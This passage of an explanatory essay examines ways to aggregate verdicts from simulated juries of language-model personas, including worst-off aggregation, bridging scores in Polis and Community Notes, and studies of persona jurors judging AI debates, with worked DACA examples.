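*(1/α) × log of the average of exp(α rᵢ)*

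As *α* approaches zero, this becomes the plain average. With large negative values of *α*, the result approaches the worst-off group's reward, and with large positive values, the best-off group's. In the table, P still beats Q when *α* is −1 (0.58 to 0.57), but Q wins when *α* is −5 (0.56 to 0.40). Whoever chooses *α* is deciding how much extra a disadvantaged group's dissatisfaction should count.

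Under worst-off aggregation, the number of seats a group holds makes no difference. Group 3 could have one seat or eleven, and Q would still win. But changing which groups exist could reverse the result, since merging Group 3 with a group that scored P higher would hide Group 3's low score. Worst-off aggregation also depends even more than averaging does on groups using the scale in the same way. If one group's jurors mark everything harshly, their score is always the lowest and decides every verdict.

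*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compares these methods for training a small model, Gemma 2B. It uses international opinion surveys by the Pew Research Center and treats each country as a group. The model either predicted how people would answer a question or ranked the possible answers by popularity. A separate small model for each country then scored how well the response fitted that country. The setup was federated, meaning that countries shared their scores but not their data. The paper also tests an adaptive method that gives more weight to countries the model has served badly.

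Srewa and colleagues' results are close and mixed, although they conclude that the adaptive method is consistently fairer while staying competitive on quality. In one test of ordering answers, the adaptive method had the best average score, 0.61, compared with 0.58 for plain averaging and 0.53 for worst-off aggregation. For the worst-served country, plain averaging did best at 0.47, followed by the adaptive method at 0.45 and worst-off aggregation, which is designed to protect that country, at 0.44. Their discussion gives the adaptive method's worst-country score as 0.61, but their table lists that figure as its average.

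The adaptive method could hardly have differed from averaging on some measures. It switches to a plain average when the countries' scores are nearly equal, at 0.9 or more on a fairness index that runs from 0 to 1. When predicting answers, the model already scored 0.97 or 0.98 on this index for three of the six measures before this training. In the formulas, two of the rewards are also distances, for which a lower number means a better fit, yet worst-off aggregation takes the lowest number. Unless the code reverses the sign first, the method uses the score of the best-served country.

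Srewa and colleagues trained a model to predict opinions and didn't ask anyone to choose between opposing answers, so their experiment is weak evidence about how juries would decide. They also say their survey data may make agreement between groups relatively easy. On DACA, supporters and opponents would probably give each side's case very different scores, and worst-off aggregation would then favour the side whose opponents disliked it less.

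## Bridging scores: rewarding agreement across groups

A side that holds most of the seats on a jury can win every majority vote without any support from the other side. A bridging score makes this harder by ranking answers by how well people who usually disagree accept them, though an answer that both sides accept isn't necessarily true or fair. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) use "bridging" to describe systems that increase understanding and trust across divides. Their examples include social media feeds, platforms that collect the opinions of large groups, and human-facilitated discussions. Their aim of making room for productive conflict and cooperation is broader than picking the winner of a debate.

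### Multiplying approval across groups

Polis is an online platform where participants vote on one another's short statements about a public issue. It sorts participants into opinion groups and looks for statements with "group-informed consensus", which *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes as a high estimated probability of approval both inside and outside any given group.

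To score a statement, one multiplies its approval rates in all the groups, after smoothing them so that very small groups don't produce extreme values. A common way to smooth is to add one imaginary approval and one imaginary rejection to each group. If *a* of a group's *n* members approve, the group's rate becomes

*(a + 1) / (n + 2)*

Suppose a jury deciding on DACA has eight Democrats and four Republicans, and each juror approves every policy they could accept. All eight Democrats and no Republicans approve Policy X, which is to pass the DREAM Act. Four Democrats and three Republicans approve Policy Y, which is to keep DACA's temporary protection from deportation.

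| Measure | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total approval | 8/12 = 67% | 7/12 = 58% | X |
| Product of smoothed rates | 9/10 × 1/6 = 0.15 | 5/10 × 4/6 = 0.33 | Y |
| Approval in the least favourable group | 0% | 50% | Y |

The number of seats in each group has little effect on the product. If the jury had 20 Democrats and four Republicans with the same approval rates, X's lead in total approval would grow to 83% to 54%, but Y would still win on the product, by 0.33 to 0.16.

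The choice of groups matters much more. Suppose the designer instead divides the same 12 jurors by religion into two groups of six, each with four Democrats and two Republicans. Four jurors in each group approve X, while four in one group and three in the other approve Y. X now wins on the product, 0.39 to 0.31, even though no juror has changed their vote.

Splitting one group can have the same effect. If the designer splits the Democrats into the four who approve Y and the four who don't, and keeps the Republicans together, X wins by 0.12 to 0.09. Each policy now has a group that rejects it unanimously, so both would score zero without smoothing.

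Multiplying also doesn't guarantee that every group approves of the winner. With five groups and no smoothing, a statement with 80% approval in every group scores 0.33. A statement with 95% approval in four groups and only 40% in the fifth gets almost the same score. A designer who wants to protect the fifth group should instead use the lowest group rate, which is 80% for the first statement and 40% for the second.

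Bridging scores work properly only if jurors can approve both answers. Suppose each juror must pick one side of a debate, and shares *p* and *q* of two groups pick yes. Without smoothing, yes scores *pq* and no scores *(1 − p)(1 − q)*, so yes wins when

*p + q > 1*

Comparing the lowest group rates gives the same result. With two groups and forced choices, both methods only give the groups equal weight. If seven of the eight Democrats choose yes and all four Republicans choose no, the no side wins with the support of one Democrat, which shows little agreement across parties. A jury that uses a bridging score should collect approvals instead of forced choices, even when the debate has only two sides.

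### Where the groups come from

Polis groups participants by how they vote, without asking for their party or religion. It puts everyone's votes in a table and uses principal component analysis to find the directions along which the votes differ most. It then places each participant on a two-dimensional map based on these directions, and a clustering procedure divides the map into groups. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that Polis identified five groups among the 104 people who voted online in a vTaiwan consultation on AI regulation in late 2024.

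*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) questions each step. Most participants don't vote on every statement, so Polis fills each gap with that statement's average vote. Principal component analysis wasn't designed for yes-or-no data, and the paper casts doubt on whether the standard clustering method suits deliberation. These technical choices can have political consequences, since regrouping 12 jurors can reverse a verdict.

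A simulated jury avoids missing votes because the developer can have every juror vote on every statement. The developer still has to decide how many groups to look for and which statements to use. If half the statements are about border security, the groups will mostly reflect opinions on border security.

### Community Notes uses a scale instead of groups

Community Notes, which began in 2021 as Birdwatch, lets users of X (then called Twitter) write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts. Other users rate the notes, and X shows only those that score well enough. Under the original rule, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". A bridging algorithm replaced that rule in March 2022. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) documents that the company announced the change to raters in a banner.

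Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the algorithm. It predicts how rater *u* will rate note *n*, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

*predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ*

- *μ* is a baseline for all ratings.
- *iᵤ* is how generously this rater rates notes in general.
- *iₙ* is how helpful people find the note after allowing for everything else in the formula.
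- *fᵤ* and *fₙ* are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints.

The product *fᵤfₙ* raises the prediction if the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. Only the note term, *iₙ*, counts towards publication.

Nobody tells the algorithm who is left-wing or right-wing. It starts with arbitrary positions and adjusts all the numbers together to make this total, summed over every rating, as small as possible:

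*(actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15(μ² + iᵤ² + iₙ²) + 0.03(fᵤ² + fₙ²)*

The penalties keep the fitted values small. The penalty on the note term is five times the penalty on the viewpoint positions, so the fit attributes ratings to viewpoint where possible. A note gets a high *iₙ* only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful.

Suppose the baseline is 0.3, raters have positions of +0.7 or −0.7, and none is unusually generous. A partisan note has a position of +0.8 and a note term of 0.1. Raters on its side should give it 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.56 = 0.96, and raters on the other side should give it 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.56 = −0.16. A second note has a position of 0 and a note term of 0.45, so everyone should give it 0.75. If nine of ten raters are on the partisan note's side, the partisan note gets the higher average rating (0.85 against 0.75), but the algorithm publishes only the second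 note.

In the 2022 version, X published a note if its *iₙ* was at least 0.40 and labelled it unhelpful if *iₙ* was −0.08 or lower. Notes in between needed more ratings. The 0.4 threshold is still in use, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025), whose updated sample runs to June 2026. X has since added extra models for particular topics and groups of users, and a rule that a note's position must be between −0.5 and 0.5 (Andreou and Sirivianos, *Two Fault Lines*, 2026).

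A jury of 12 that judges a single debate can't use this method, because one set of ballots isn't enough to estimate anyone's viewpoint. Wojcik and colleagues kept only raters with at least ten ratings. A developer could ask the simulated jurors to judge a few dozen practice debates first, which would be tedious for people but would take little compute for models.

### Evidence that the bridging rule works

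Wojcik and colleagues, all then at Twitter, surveyed thousands of the platform's users. In December 2021, people who saw a note chosen by a bridging algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. People who saw a note chosen under the 84% rule were 22% less likely to agree. Democrats rated the bridging notes about three percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by other methods, and Republicans rated them about ten points more helpful.

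The 41% is probably too high, because the researchers used that survey to pick the best of several algorithms, and the best result in such a comparison is usually partly luck. When they tested the chosen algorithm on new notes in April 2022, the reduction was 26%. That still suggests the notes inform people, but it is much closer to the old rule's result.

Republicans also remained less enthusiastic about the selected notes. Nearly 80% of Democrats in the April survey found them helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. The algorithm learned only from Birdwatch volunteers' ratings, and a note that appeals to Republican volunteers may not appeal to Republicans in general.

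### AI writers and predicted approval

Most research on AI in Community Notes has kept people as the judges. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes that both people and language models write notes but only people rate them. The ratings would help train the models to write better notes, a method the paper calls reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). RLCF would reward approval across viewpoints, whereas ordinary preference training rewards average approval.

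X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 2026 one of these writers, the Community Writer, was producing 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X published as helpful. Miller and colleagues work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI and built the Community Writer.

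The Community Writer tries to predict the raters' verdict before they see a note:

1. Two versions of the Grok language model each draft up to three notes. Developers trained one of them on what people had previously found helpful.
2. A smaller model selects each version's best draft by predicting how helpful people will find it.
3. Further models reject drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. One predicts whether a note will earn the helpful label, another compares it with recent failures, and a third checks its sources against screenshots.
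4. Once people start rating the note, a statistical model counts ratings from each part of the viewpoint scale. It deletes the note if success looks unlikely, sometimes after only three ratings.

These predictions save people a lot of work. The Community Writer's notes used only 22% of all ratings but made up more than half of the published notes. The predictions are much less reliable as a substitute for the vote. Even after this filtering, only 8% to 10.5% of the posts for which the Community Writer submitted a note ended up with one that people rated helpful, depending on how X selected the posts. Some of the other notes may have had too few raters, since a note needs about ten ratings to succeed. Still, a system that published every note its models approved would mostly publish notes that had never won agreement across viewpoints.

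An independent AI writer did somewhat better on this measure. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker report that people rated 13% of the AI writer's notes helpful, a higher rate than 85% of individual human writers had. The rate for human notes as a whole was higher, at 18%. The AI writer's notes arrived later and collected fewer ratings, which lowered their scores, so the comparison may understate their quality.

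Supernotes, a system by De, Bakker and colleagues, combines several proposed notes into one. According to Miller and colleagues, its designers tested it with recruited participants outside the live platform. Tessler and colleagues' Habermas Machine is closer to a simulated jury than Supernotes is, but its voting rule gives no extra weight to agreement between opposing groups.

Predicted raters could be most useful where real ones are scarce. In Andreou and Sirivianos's data, the typical note in Greek had 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X published 7.8% of Greek notes and 10.9% of all notes. After they adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek figure rose to 11.7%, so the shortage of raters explained most of the gap. A model could supply more ratings, but its predictions would have to reflect what divides Greek readers, and there would be few real ratings to train it on.

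### Bland answers and rejected truths

Critics of bridging worry that it rewards statements nobody could object to. If all 12 DACA jurors approve "immigration policy should be fair and lawful", that statement scores 0.75 on the smoothed product and easily beats X and Y, but it doesn't specify what should happen to anyone.

Community Notes publishes a larger share of notes on easy topics. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 27% of notes about scams and fraud but only 7% of those about immigration. In published notes that appealed to both sides, words such as "scam" and "giveaway" were especially common.

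Every answer a jury judges addresses the same question, so an answer can't win by changing the subject, but it can still win by being vague. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) suggests looking for high approval on the parts of a discussion that matter most to people, instead of approval alone. A simpler safeguard is to admit only answers that recommend a specific policy. In a two-sided debate the sides are fixed, but a debater seeking everyone's approval might still soften its case.

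A more serious objection is that bridging lets one side block a true statement. If most Republicans on a jury refuse to accept a correct account of how DACA works, that account will score badly, however good the evidence. The Columbia Journalism Review makes this criticism of Community Notes, where most notes remain unpublished because raters who disagree about an issue also disagree about the note.

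The defence is that X can tolerate missing good notes more easily than publishing bad ones, and Wojcik and colleagues designed the algorithm with this priority. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines which found that 97% were entirely accurate. This result is reassuring about those notes, but it doesn't show how many accurate notes the system held back.

This defence works less well for a jury. If no note scores well enough, X shows the post without one, but someone who asks a jury to decide a debate expects a verdict. The jury would need a minimum score and the option to report that no answer has enough support across groups. It should also use the bridging score only to choose among answers that are factually sound.

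### More than one line of disagreement

Community Notes places each rater on a single scale, which external research has linked to the left–right divide. In 2022, Wojcik and colleagues found that adding a second scale barely improved predictions, but they had only about 124,000 ratings after filtering. Andreou and Sirivianos fitted the model to 212.9 million ratings. They then used a smaller, more recent dataset to test how well it predicted ratings left out of training. A second scale reduced the error by 6.0%, and a third by only 0.3%.

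They interpret the second scale as trust in institutions such as public health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Two people can vote for the same party and still disagree about whether to believe official statistics. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most.

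X might not have published the missing notes even if it had used two scales. Their note terms were low in both versions of the model, and some may have been less helpful. But the single scale hides the reason for the low score. A note appears to have weak appeal, even though people at one end of the second scale found it helpful.

There is stronger evidence that a second scale exists than that it measures "trust". Andreou and Sirivianos estimated raters' positions from eight other topics and used them to predict ratings of notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine. Including the second position improved the predictions a lot, so it reflects more than opinions on those two subjects. But it correlated only modestly with the "trust" scale, and just as strongly with the left–right scale from the main analysis (0.26 in absolute value for each).

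A DACA jury could also easily divide in two ways, by party and by trust in government estimates. Suppose the yes side relies on government estimates of how the policy affects wages. Some Democrats and some Republicans might accept the estimates, while others in both parties distrust them. A score that compares only the parties would count support from those who accept the estimates as agreement between opponents. The designer could require support on both scales, which would make success harder, or on either one, which would make it easier. Andreou and Sirivianos leave that choice open.

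### How much power to give a small group

Under the lowest-group rule, a group of one juror who wants to preserve the country's ethnic majority could reduce the DREAM Act's score to zero. Multiplying the groups' rates without smoothing has the same effect.

Smoothing limits this power. The smoothed approval rate of a group of *n* jurors is *n* + 1 times as high when all of them approve as when all of them reject. A juror who is alone in a group can therefore cut an answer's score in half, while a group of four can cut it to a fifth. This is a reasonable compromise, but it makes the protection a minority gets depend on the smoothing formula, which few people affected by the verdict are likely to read.

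On a public platform, people can also organise to block an answer. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that X published about three hours after someone proposed it. The account whose claim the note disputed then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate it unhelpful. About a day later the note was no longer public. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a simulation by Truong and colleagues in which small coordinated groups could manipulate which notes appeared.

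Outsiders can't flood a simulated jury with votes in this way, because the developer controls who is on it. But the developer could still manipulate the result by choosing the jurors. A useful audit would follow *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026), which reran the scoring with the same notes and algorithm, changing only who did the rating.

In 2022, Community Notes tried to remove bad raters by calculating provisional labels, then dropping anyone who had agreed with fewer than 66% of them. Together, this filter and a check on the notes that raters had written themselves removed about half of the raters. The provisional labels already required some agreement across viewpoints, so the filter didn't simply remove one party. Still, it could exclude someone with an unusual but sincere point of view. Alimohammadi and colleagues argue that systems like this pressure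 minority raters to follow the majority, and they propose weighting raters by demonstrated reliability instead.

### When simulated opponents agree too easily

Bridging scores reward agreement between opponents, so they are especially vulnerable to error when simulated opponents don't really hold opposing views. Model jurors share many of their errors, and those with different personas often vote alike. If the simulated Republicans on a DACA jury differ from the other jurors only in their party language, their approval is weak evidence that real Republicans would approve.

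In the example with eight Democrats and four Republicans, Y wins because three Republicans approve it. Suppose the real people those three represent would all reject it. Y's score should then be 5/10 × 1/6 = 0.08, which is below X's 0.15. Three inaccurate simulations out of 12 would have reversed the verdict, and the wrong result would look like an impressive compromise.

Caricature causes the opposite error, in which the jury misses common ground that exists. For example, exaggerated Republican jurors may reject a compromise that real Republicans would accept.

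Another risk is that a viewpoint scale learned from simulated ballots may not measure political views. The Community Notes algorithm finds whatever divides its raters most, which for real users is largely politics. Prompted jurors might instead be divided most by a preference for long answers. The algorithm would then reward answers that please both jurors who like length and jurors who don't, and political agreement would hardly count. A developer should check whether the jurors' positions on the scale match the political views they are supposed to have, or fit the scale to real people's ratings instead.

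The developer can also check the winning answer without polling the whole population. The most important thing to check is whether the less favourable group accepts it. In the example, the developer would show Y to a sample of real Republicans and ask whether they could live with it. If far fewer than three-quarters say yes, the agreement among the simulated jurors probably doesn't reflect real agreement between the parties.

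## Simulated juries as judges of AI debates

Most experiments with simulated jurors and AI debates score the verdict against a known answer or against what people in general prefer. These scores can show whether a jury decides well, but they are much weaker evidence of whether each juror judges as the people it represents would.

### A small trial for chatbot answers

*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* describes a system that stages a trial to decide which of two chatbot answers is better. Advocates argue for each answer, a judge scores the arguments, and five jurors vote. The jurors' personas are a retired ethics professor, a young environmental activist, a middle-aged business owner, a social worker and a technology entrepreneur. The majority wins, and the judge's score breaks ties. The system uses GPT-4-Turbo for every role.

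The trial has two formats. In the one that uses fewer resources, three advocates per answer write their arguments in parallel, and the system merges them into one case for each side. In the other, one advocate per side argues for up to five rounds and uses the judge's feedback to improve. The debate ends early if the gap between the two scores stabilizes or the budget runs out, and 58% of debates ended by the second round.

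Accuracy here means agreement with human preferences. On MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot questions, the lower-compute format matched human preferences 85.1% of the time and the higher-compute format 86.3%, compared with 72.5% for GPT-4-Turbo choosing directly. When Llama 3 70B was the judge, the lower-compute format improved agreement much less, from 68.3% to 73.9%.

Most of the improvement came from the number of jurors. A lone juror scored 72.5% without a persona and 74.8% with one, while five jurors scored 81.3% without personas and 85.1% with them. The debate's contribution is less clear, because a judge that saw no debate also scored 72.5%, the same as the lone juror without a persona. Either that juror had no debate to read, or reading it did not change its score.

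The size of the gain is also puzzling, because five persona jurors reportedly beat one by 10.3 points and majority voting can explain at most 7 of them. Any two of the five personas voted the same way 89.5% of the time, so they disagreed on 10.5% of items. For a given amount of disagreement, voting helps most when three jurors are right and two are wrong. The majority is then right although only 60% of the jurors are, a gain of 40 points, and six of the ten possible pairs disagree. If all the disagreement came from such splits, the majority would beat its average juror by 7 points (10.5 × 0.4 / 0.6). The reported figures may come from different questions, or the lone juror may have had less to read.

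The choice of personas hardly mattered. The D3 paper tested ten random sets of five personas on 120 questions each, drawing them from a pool of 50 that were mostly professional roles in fields such as law, medicine and education. The random sets averaged 85.9%, the hand-picked set scored 86.1%, and jurors with no persona scored 82.7%. The paper interprets this as a sign that the system is robust, which is fair if the jury's job is to predict general preferences. But if the jury is meant to represent different people, getting nearly the same results after replacing every juror is a bad sign.

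One reason may be that the jurors, although they vote separately, all read the judge's scores and feedback along with the arguments before voting.

Personas raised accuracy by 5.7 points on writing, reasoning, ethics and role-play, but by only 0.5 points on coding, maths and facts. With personas, accuracy was about 81% on both groups of questions, below the 85.1% for the whole benchmark, so these figures probably come from a different sample. The pattern is still plausible, since a persona can't change whether code runs. The extra accuracy on ethics means that the jury got closer to the human annotators' preferences, but it doesn't show that the activist juror voted as an activist would.

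### One persona, one real person

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared persona judges with the real people they were based on. Each judge worked alone, so the study tested potential jurors individually rather than as a jury.

The debates concerned 121 claims about COVID-19, for example that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued both sides for three rounds, citing reference sources, and the judge could ask questions. Of the 68 human judges, half accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of it. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy fell slightly with a single adviser, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

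GPT-4o also served as the judge, with a persona that included a participant's age, gender, education, politics and beliefs about the virus's origin, vaccines and masks. In one condition, the debaters saw this persona too and could tailor their arguments to it. Accuracy after the debate was 78.5% in that condition and 77.3% when only the judge had the persona. GPT-4o without a persona scored 69.8%, and the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B scored 70.7%.

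Tailoring therefore added very little, perhaps because both debaters could do it and their efforts cancelled out. The persona alone added 7.5 points, which is odd because a description of a 50-year-old sceptic shouldn't help a model assess a claim about aerosols. The description may have made GPT-4o read the arguments more carefully, but the experiment doesn't show why it helped.

A persona judge that outperforms the person it represents has, in one sense, failed to represent them. Rahman and colleagues measured how often the model and the human gave the same verdict on the same claim. After a debate, the model's verdict matched the human's 66.1% of the time when it was given a persona and 67.9% when it was not. For sceptical participants, agreement was 64.8% with the persona and 70.4% without.

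Some of that agreement arises because both judges were often right. Two judges who are right 78.5% and 70.1% of the time, and whose verdicts are otherwise independent, would agree on about 61% of claims (0.785 × 0.701 + 0.215 × 0.299). The observed 66.1% is about five points higher. For the judge without a persona, the same calculation gives 58%, and the observed agreement was ten points higher. By this rough measure, the persona made GPT-4o more accurate at checking facts but a worse stand-in for the participant.

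Personas didn't help the model imitate the human better in debates, but with a single adviser, they raised its agreement with the human from 52.2% to 64.7%.

### Panels with a right or wrong majority

Carro and colleagues tested actual panels in 2026 and controlled what most of the members believed. They used 100 pairs of true and false statements about developments such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. The statements follow from more general beliefs. For example, someone who thinks that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will tend to accept the false statement that the United States gave up on supersonic airliners in the 1970s because research showed they weren't viable. The true statement in that pair is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights. No outside expert checked the statements.

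Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three short rounds. The researchers analysed 507 judgments by people. About half of these people began with the correct general belief and half with the mistaken one. Those who judged a debate alone improved from 41.3% to 57.6%. Those who questioned a single adviser fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

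To see how voting would affect accuracy, Carro and colleagues took people who had separately judged the same debate, grouped them into 72 panels of three, and combined their judgments. When votes were weighted by each person's confidence, the panels' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With plain majority votes, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Both gains are 19.4 points, so confidence weighting didn't increase the effect of the debate. After the debate, confidence-weighted votes were 2.8 points more accurate than majority votes, a difference of two panels out of 72.

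For the model panels, the researchers instructed each juror to hold a particular general belief. A panel of three had two jurors with one belief and one with the other, and a panel of seven split four to three. Every debate went to one panel with a correct majority and another with a mistaken majority, and the two panels differed in only one juror's belief. All these jurors ran on Claude Sonnet 4.

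| Panel | Rule | Correct verdicts, majority with correct belief | Correct verdicts, majority with mistaken belief | All panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | Majority vote | 83.3% | 41.7% | 62.5% |
| Three people | Weighted by confidence | 86.1% | 44.4% | 65.3% |
| Three model jurors | Majority vote | 95.5% | 12.1% | 53.8% |
| Three model jurors | Weighted by confidence | 95.5% | 15.2% | 55.3% |
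| Three model jurors | Forced consensus | 81.9% | 8.1% | 44.0% |
| Seven model jurors | Majority vote | 91.9% | 20.7% | 56.3% |
| Seven model jurors | Weighted by confidence | 81.3% | 42.9% | 62.1% |

Changing one juror's belief in a panel of three changed the accuracy of the majority vote by 83 percentage points, so the verdict must have changed in at least 83% of the debates. Debate raised average accuracy by only about three points, from 50.5% to 53.8%, and produced no statistically significant gain under any of the voting rules, with three jurors or seven. In this experiment, the choice of jurors largely determined the verdict before the debate began, which is a serious reason for caution about reserving seats for a false belief.

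The averages in the last column depend on having equal numbers of panels with correct and mistaken majorities. If three-quarters of the human panels had started with a mistaken majority, weighted voting would have been right about 55% of the time instead of 65% (0.75 × 44.4 + 0.25 × 86.1). Debate shifted many people's views, but panels whose members were mostly misinformed still usually got the answer wrong.

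Weighting by confidence had its largest effect in the panels of seven. It more than doubled the accuracy of panels with a mistaken majority, but lost some correct verdicts in other panels. This is probably because jurors with the correct belief were slightly more confident on average, so three of them could sometimes outweigh four opponents. That advantage existed before the debate, when the weighted panels of seven were already 63.1% accurate.

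Relying on the same luck in other cases would be unwise. Among people, confidence after the debate was a useful sign of accuracy, and keeping only judgments with a confidence of at least 75 raised accuracy from 61.3% to 74.0%. Among the model jurors, confidence mostly followed the assigned belief, and jurors with the mistaken belief were less confident when they answered correctly. A vote weighted by confidence therefore gives the least influence to a juror that has just changed its mind for a good reason.

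### Jurors who don't change their minds like people

The results for single judges explain part of the difference. People who began with the mistaken belief went from 20.0% to 44.4% after reading a debate. The debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 with the same belief further from the truth, from 13.1% to 8.1%, and did the same to GPT-5.2, which fell from 16.7% to 5.6%.

Other models behaved more like people. With the mistaken belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% and GPT-4o from 17.7% to 26.8%. Carro and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 for every single-model panel, so panels of Gemini 2.5 Pro might have gained more from debate.

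The jurors' instructions may also have caused some of the stubbornness. Each juror had to answer authentically from its assigned perspective, but also revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A juror that ignores good evidence could be following the first instruction. This problem affects any persona juror in a debate, because the designer has to specify how firmly the juror holds its views and rarely has data on how firmly the real person holds them.

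The researchers also tried to assign beliefs to small open models by changing their internal activations. Their method, persona capping, adds to these activations only when they point too weakly in the persona's direction. With capping alone, jurors' answers before the debate matched the assigned belief 58.0% of the time. A model that ignored the belief would average 50%, since any answer fits one of the two beliefs. Written instructions reached 76.3%, and instructions, demographic personas and capping together reached 79.0%. Capping also lowered Gemma 3 4B's accuracy, from 72.3% with no assigned belief to 61.5% when capping was supposed to give it the correct one. Changing activations was therefore a poor substitute for instructions in these tests, which covered only models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

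### When jurors talk to each other

Real juries discuss a case before they vote. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, small groups of people talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate. Their accuracy barely changed (63.0% before, 62.2% after), while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. Discussions between one person and two models produced no significant gain in accuracy either.

The model jurors exchanged views for three rounds. In panels of three running on Claude Sonnet 4, jurors who were in the minority after the debate changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for jurors in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%.

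The majority on these panels was wrong half the time, so giving in to it was not a reliable way to reach the right answer. With the consensus requirement, accuracy fell from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0% after the discussion. Nearly all the loss came from panels that had started with a correct majority.

The number of correct panels fell by 19, partly because of how Carro and colleagues scored them. They counted a panel as wrong if it never reached agreement, which happened in 4.1% of the 386 panels, or about 16. Much of the fall could therefore come from hung juries rather than wrong answers. Forced consensus still compares badly with voting, because a vote would have produced a verdict in those cases. But a user is better off learning that the jury couldn't agree than receiving a confident wrong answer.

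The researchers also suggest that wrong answers may be more persuasive than right ones. In panels of three, 25.8% of minority jurors who held the correct answer abandoned it, while 17.7% of those who held a wrong answer switched to the correct one. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. However, the difference in panels of three was not statistically significant after adjusting for confidence and the number of tests. The evidence that jurors follow the majority is much stronger.

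Discussion worked better in diverse panels, which drew on five models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash) and gave each juror a demographic persona with a disability status, religion, race, gender and political party. In panels of seven, accuracy rose from 58.3% after the debate to 64.3% after the discussion. Among jurors who held the minority view, only 11.1% of those who were right abandoned the correct answer, while 27.8% of those who were wrong switched to it.

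That is the study's most encouraging result for juries, but these jurors had scored 61.3% before the debate, so the whole process gained three points. The figures also count individual jurors' answers after the discussion. Carro and colleagues didn't test voting with diverse panels, so nobody knows how often such a jury's verdict would have been right.

It is also unclear whether the diversity of models or of personas helped, because the diverse panels varied both together. The models are the more likely cause, since they differed greatly in how they responded to debates, and a random set of demographic labels gives a juror no new knowledge of black holes. Separating the two effects would require testing one panel of five models without personas and another of five personas on a single model.

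### Why a persona helped in one study and hurt in the other

GPT-4o judged debates in both studies. Giving it a persona raised its accuracy after the debate from 69.8% to at least 77.3% in Rahman and colleagues' study. In Carro and colleagues' study, giving it a general belief that was correct in half the cases lowered its accuracy after the debate from 84.8% to 60.9%.

The two studies' results probably differ mainly because the assigned beliefs determined the answer more closely in the later one. A person can distrust vaccines and still judge correctly whether a particular mask blocks aerosols. Before the COVID-19 debates in the earlier study, sceptical people were right 62.0% of the time and people with mainstream views 64.2%, so general outlook made very little difference. The beliefs in the later study were designed to imply the answer. For example, someone who thinks quantum computers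 don't exist would find it very hard to accept that thousands will be operating by 2030. Carro and colleagues similarly suggest that the studies may differ in how strongly the assigned belief overrides the model's existing knowledge.

The debaters' information also differed. In the COVID-19 debates, they could cite sources that the judge didn't have. In the later study, they relied on facts that the judge models mostly had already. Without an assigned belief, those models averaged 79.6% accuracy before the debate, so the debate could give them little new information. Assigning a judge a mistaken belief in effect told it to disregard information it already had.

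The two studies also measure success differently. The 78.5% figure comes from comparing different kinds of judge after a debate, and it includes questions GPT-4o could already answer correctly. Most of the later study's figures compare the same judge before and after a debate. On that measure, debate significantly improved GPT-4o's accuracy, from 53.8% to 60.9%, even when it was assigned a belief. The results therefore conflict less than they first appear to.

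A model may still follow the arguments when its persona contains only demographic details and loosely related opinions, but it may not if the persona states a belief about the point in dispute. A jury on DACA would need many personas with such beliefs.

### Debates with no answer key

All these percentages could be calculated only because the questions had known answers. Carro and colleagues explain that they chose factual questions because a change of mind on a political topic wouldn't show whether anyone's judgment had improved. Their 2025 experiment and the one by Radharapu and colleagues used contested questions, but with single judges, so neither shows how a jury would decide.

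Carro and colleagues plan a separate study of subjective questions, which they expect to need different measures, such as bias and fairness. For a representative jury, the most informative measure would be how often a simulated juror and its real counterpart give the same verdict after the same debate, which Rahman and colleagues reported only briefly. A debate about DACA has no correct answer that would draw both to the same verdict and inflate their agreement. A simulated juror that matched its counterpart only 66% of the time would be a weak representative, because a coin toss would match 50% of the time.

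Some findings from the factual experiments also apply to moral questions. Jurors who give in to a majority could do so on a moral question as easily as on one about aircraft, and a DACA jury would then lose the dissent it was meant to record. The finding that diverse panels benefit from discussion applies less well, because jurors with mistaken beliefs improved by abandoning them, and there is no equivalent improvement for a juror who values the rule of law more than the others do.

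### What rhetoric does to a persona

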